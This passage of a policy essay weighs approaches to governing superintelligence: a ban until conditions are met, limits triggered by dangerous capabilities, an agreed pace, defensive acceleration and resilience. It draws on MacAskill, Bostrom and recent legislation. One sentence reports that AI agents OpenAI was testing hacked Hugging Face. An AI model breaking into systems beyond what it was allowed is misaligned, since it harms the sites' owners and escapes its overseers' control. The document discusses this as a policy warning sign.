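Suppose the two developers agree to be careful, and inspectors have a probability q of catching a cheat early enough for the other developer to become hasty too. Cheating is worth 49 if inspectors catch it in time and 70 if they do not, or 70 − 21q on average. That is less than the 63 from keeping the agreement when q is above one-third, so inspectors could miss more than half of cheating and still make it unattractive.

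False alarms slightly raise the minimum q. If there is a 10% chance that inspectors wrongly accuse a careful developer and set off a race, keeping the agreement is worth only 61.6, and q has to be above 40%.

The hard part may be catching a cheat early enough. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that the United States and China would face the choice of whether to cheat repeatedly, and that their spies would probably notice if the other side sped up. In the example, a side that cheats gains 7 once and loses 14 in every later round, so it ends up worse off unless cheating wins the race outright and there are no later rounds. MacAskill accepts that during an intelligence explosion, a country might hope to overtake its rival before the rival found out.

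Hardware is much easier to check than software, because a better algorithm might leave no outward sign. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count each other's missile silos, because neither would let inspectors in. A data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for several hundred thousand homes, is similarly hard to hide. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are running a model for customers or training a dangerous one. To check that, a treaty would need inspectors on site or chips that keep a tamper-proof record of their work.

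### Prohibition until conditions are met

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, signed it.

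Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a stricter ban. According to Bostrom's summary, their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a treaty of unlimited duration covering advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Including algorithms makes sense because better software would weaken a limit on chips alone. Yudkowsky and Soares still seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, and they suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could help make it safe.

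Supporters of a ban think governments should not wait for clearer evidence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges them to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". A warning shot is an incident serious enough to alarm governments but not to end civilisation. In the summer of 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

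In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders and the congressman Greg Casar introduced a bill to put a ban into law. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise its main parts:

- Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence.
- Companies must pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models.
- People who break the ban can go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies can face a "corporate death penalty".
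- The United States must seek a worldwide ban, using treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The bill's ban on superintelligence would be permanent, whereas the ban proposed in the 2025 statement would end once the statement's two conditions were met. A later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, so the two proposals differ mainly in what their supporters are asking for.

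The bill also defines superintelligence more broadly than usual. Its definition, which is closer to AGI, covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, November 2026) argues that the bill would cover systems people already use. That depends on how courts read "broad", since today's best models match people at many tasks and fail at others. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

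The largest weakness of a national ban is that other countries need not follow it. In the two-player example, a developer that is careful while its rival is hasty gets 28, its worst result, and the risk of catastrophe stays at 30% because the hasty rival always wins. A ban in one country could still slow everyone if that country were far ahead or controlled chips that the others needed. The United States is in a fairly strong position in both respects, but a ban would use up its lead.

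A ban that can be lifted only when experts agree could also last for decades, because their estimates of the risk of catastrophe range from 1% to 20%. Supporters can reply that nobody should build superintelligence while experts disagree so widely. This is a reasonable answer for people who care mostly about future generations, but people who are already old or ill may die before superintelligence could help them.

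### Limits that apply when a danger appears

Several AI companies have promised to limit themselves if their models gain certain abilities. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. Typically, if a model could substantially help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the company promises not to release it without strong safeguards. People with very different forecasts can accept such a rule, because anyone who thinks AI will never gain the ability gives up nothing by agreeing to it.

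The limit has to leave a margin because a company may discover late that a model has passed it. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the company tests for it every six months. A model could reach 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the limit before anyone noticed, so the company should set the limit at about a third of the level it considers dangerous.

A voluntary limit is also weakest when rivals are close. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. As in the two-player example, a company that expects its rival to be hasty loses by staying careful, and only a rule that binds both companies can change this.

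Three American states have begun to turn such promises into law. The main requirements are listed below, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
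| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, have independent auditors check them every year |

These laws mostly let companies choose their own limits. They make it harder for a company to drop a promise quietly, but they set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. The penalties are also small. New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Such a fine would hardly deter a company that thought moving fast would win the race.

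Dario Amodei defends starting with transparency laws. According to Shakeel Hashim's Transformer article *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*, Amodei wants these laws to produce the evidence that lawmakers need for stricter rules, and warns that detailed rules made too soon could become "safety theater". Hashim replies that this approach is too slow on Amodei's own forecast. In January 2026, Amodei thought very powerful AI was one or two years away, yet California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly mild law.

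Hashim's objection is strong, and the Illinois audits will begin only around the end of the period Amodei had in mind. But Illinois added independent audits just ten months after California acted, so transparency laws may have made stricter ones easier to pass. Congress has not followed either state. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

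Other countries could impose limits of their own. Aguirre (2026), writing in *Statement* as head of the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to require a licence before companies develop a dangerous system and again before they release it. Each country would also keep companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements out of its market. This would give a country with no AI industry some influence, but it would have much less effect on a company that kept its best model for its own research, because the company would not be selling that model.

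### An agreed pace

Governments could also agree on how fast to let AI advance. MacAskill suggests that countries might limit the number of chips or power stations they build each year. One country could announce a limit and keep to it, and another could then do the same. MacAskill thinks leaders in both Washington and Beijing would want to slow a very rapid advance in AI, because people who already hold power have little reason to gamble on a new world order.

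World leaders discussed the idea at the United Nations in September 2026. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by Finland's president, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before deployment. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states is a much weaker measure than imposing a limit. Neither the United States nor China signed the call.

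In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the Prime Minister of Canada published, six governments and ten companies committed in November to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers did not. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. This would make companies' safety claims easier to compare, but the declaration does not limit the pace of AI development.

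The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, are holding a Super Intelligence Dialogue that is about AI in general, despite its name. Trump signed an order in September replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the Chinese government calls the talks the AI Dialogue. The first exchange took place while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

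Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit without a formal AI agreement. In statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments said they would hold further talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the next meeting by November.

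That month, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

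An incident channel could stop an accident from starting a war, but it wouldn't slow AI development. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles in 1972. If superintelligence is five years away, a similar nine-year gap between an incident channel and a treaty limiting AI would be too long.

MacAskill also describes a way to slow down without an agreement. A country with a large lead could pause its own AI development at the most dangerous moments. A six-month lead, for instance, would allow six months of extra safety work before a rival caught up. But countries get a lead by racing, and their rivals respond by racing harder. A country that kept its lead might also end up with enough power to rule everyone else, so MacAskill prefers versions in which several companies or a coalition of democracies share control.

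### How a pause could go wrong

In Bostrom's models, a short pause once AGI exists is often the best choice, but he also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several concern who would obey the pause. Development might move to less careful companies or less cooperative countries, or go underground. If a pause exempted national security, work could shift from civilian laboratories to military ones, with less openness and a greater risk of a coup. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or start a conflict by accusing each other of cheating.

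People who want a pause generally answer that it should be international and that governments should enforce it by restricting the supply of chips. This is more practical than it sounds, because a few places control the supply. MacAskill notes that essential parts of the chip industry are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and that new factories take a long time to build. A secret project could still use chips it already had. Sanders and Casar mention no military exemption in their summary, but American forces would be unlikely to accept a ban that Chinese forces could ignore.

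Bostrom also warns of an "overhang". If a pause stops companies from training larger models while chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could leap forward when the pause ends. Suppose that in each year of a three-year pause, software efficiency triples and the computing power available for the largest training run grows 4.5-fold. A company could then train a model with almost 2,500 times as much effective computing power as the last one before the pause (27 × 91). Both trends would probably weaken if nobody could train large models, but even a tenth of that increase would be dangerous.

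Yudkowsky and Soares would prevent an overhang by also stopping work on chips and algorithms, which would mean giving up much more. A regulator could instead end the pause gradually, in seven steps that each allow about three times as much computing power as the one before. These steps would cover the full increase, with time for tests after each. This would work only if every major developer took the same steps.

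Timing a pause is harder. One that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. If governments ignored warnings and nothing terrible happened, people might stop listening to those who gave the warnings. Miotti and others who want to act now think acting too late is much worse than acting too early, because evidence that would convince everyone might arrive only with the catastrophe. Starting a pause when a model crossed an agreed limit would avoid part of this dispute, provided the tests for that limit worked.

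Finally, a pause might never end. Bostrom fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban and that the apparatus for enforcing it could make governments more totalitarian. MacAskill's general remedy is to give major new laws and institutions an expiry date, and Thomas Jefferson similarly thought that every law should lapse after 19 years. People who wanted to keep a ban would then have to win a new vote. The 2025 statement instead sets conditions that require people who want to end the ban to prove their case. Anyone who fears extinction more than stagnation should prefer the statement's approach.

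A pause needs a better chance of being well made when the danger is small. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a pause, and a well-made pause would cut it to 10% while a badly made one would raise it to 25%. Pausing then reduces the risk on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being well made. If the risk instead starts at 2%, and a good pause would halve it while a bad one would still add five points, that chance has to be above 83%. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign for a pause could do some good, for example by attracting more money for safety research.

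### Protection first

Governments that cannot slow a dangerous technology may still be able to speed up the defences against it. Bostrom called this "differential technological development" in 2002, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has promoted a similar idea since 2023 as "defensive acceleration". If AI will be able to design dangerous viruses in two years and good defences will take three, people will be exposed for a year. Finishing the defences a year sooner would close that gap just as well as delaying AI by a year, without requiring rivals to agree.

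The slowest parts of a defence need to start first. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within two days of learning the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the US regulator did not authorise it until December. AI could hardly have sped up the design, but factories and trial networks that were ready in advance might have saved months. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have new vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a threat. Cheaper measures, such as testing sewage for unfamiliar viruses, can also help by detecting outbreaks earlier. If infections double every week, an outbreak found four weeks earlier has a sixteenth as many cases.

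Governments can also create institutions before the danger arrives. MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders began with interim agreements in 1964, started negotiating permanent ones in 1969 and brought those into force in 1973. Other countries joined the American-led project partly because they knew the first terms were temporary. Governments could likewise set up a joint AI project on interim terms, before anyone knows how it should finally work.

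The main problem is that attackers can use many of the same tools. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. If it finds 1,000 flaws and defenders repair 90% of them, an attacker still has 100 to choose from and may need only one. Protection also works much better against people who misuse AI than against a misaligned superintelligence, which could invent attacks that nobody had prepared for.

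### Continued development with resilience

Kapoor and colleagues want society to prepare for AI to keep improving. They favour many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and consider the most neglected to be resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. A bank is resilient, for example, if it can restore its records after an attack.

Kapoor and colleagues base their case partly on an expectation that very capable models will remain widely available. If anyone can download a model with the same abilities a year after the leading company builds one, limits on that company will help for only a year. They observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share its chief executives' belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but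 they criticise people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers.

Resilience helps against dangers nobody predicted, and most resilience measures would be worthwhile even if superintelligence never came. But it is still mainly a research programme. Kapoor and colleagues founded an organisation, STABL, in November 2026 to study how institutions need to change. The Trump administration also wants AI development to continue, but leaving companies free to develop AI does not by itself make anyone better at recovering when AI fails.

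Resilience does not help with a disaster that leaves nobody to recover. Suppose AI causes one serious disaster a year and society can recover from 99% of them. The chance of getting through 50 years without an unrecoverable disaster is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that such disasters are much rarer. If they are right that human institutions will keep the pace of change slow, people should have time to learn from small failures before they face large ones. Their approach is therefore good if change is slow, but dangerous if AI research accelerates sharply and institutions have only months to adapt.

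### Which beliefs favour which approach

Most people who disagree about these approaches also disagree about how fast AI will advance, whether its effects will be permanent and how large the risk is. Each approach also depends on something working in practice.

| Best approach | Speed | Permanence | Risk | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition until conditions are met | Superintelligence could arrive within years and with little warning | One mistake could be final | High, and safety research needs a long time | Nearly every capable country obeys |
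| Limits that apply when a danger appears | Uncertain, but gradual enough for tests to give warning | Some mistakes could be final | Uncertain | Tests are reliable, and the law binds all close rivals |
| An agreed pace | Too fast for institutions to keep up | The winner of a race could keep its power | Serious, but falling as research continues | Rivals can check on each other in time |
| Protection first | Dangerous abilities are a few years away | Good defences can contain most disasters | Mainly from people who misuse AI | Defence can keep ahead of attack |
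| Continued development with resilience | Slow, because people and institutions set the pace | Society can recover from nearly all mistakes | Many smaller harms, and little chance of extinction | Institutions really do reform |

Governments can combine these approaches. Reaching a limit on dangerous abilities could trigger an agreed pause, and better defences would make any pause more useful. Governments can also start with measures whose value hardly depends on which row is right. People who expect very capable models to be freely available will see less point in protecting them from theft, but even they should want some of the delay that protection provides.

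| Measure | If superintelligence is near and dangerous | If it is distant or fairly safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | Warns governments before something worse happens | Shows which ordinary faults need fixing |
| Giving outside testers real access | Could reveal a reason not to launch | Helps customers to judge a product |
| Protecting models from theft | Keeps dangerous abilities from criminals and reckless rivals | Protects valuable software |
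| Learning how to check that a data centre has shut down | Lets governments enforce a pause within weeks | Costs little and commits nobody to a pause |
| Keeping a US-China incident channel open | Could stop an accident from starting a war | Helps with ordinary cyberattacks |
| Preparing for engineered viruses | Removes one of the easiest ways to kill many people | Saves lives in natural pandemics |
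| Putting expiry dates on new powers | Makes it harder for emergency rule to become permanent | Clears away rules that no longer fit the technology |
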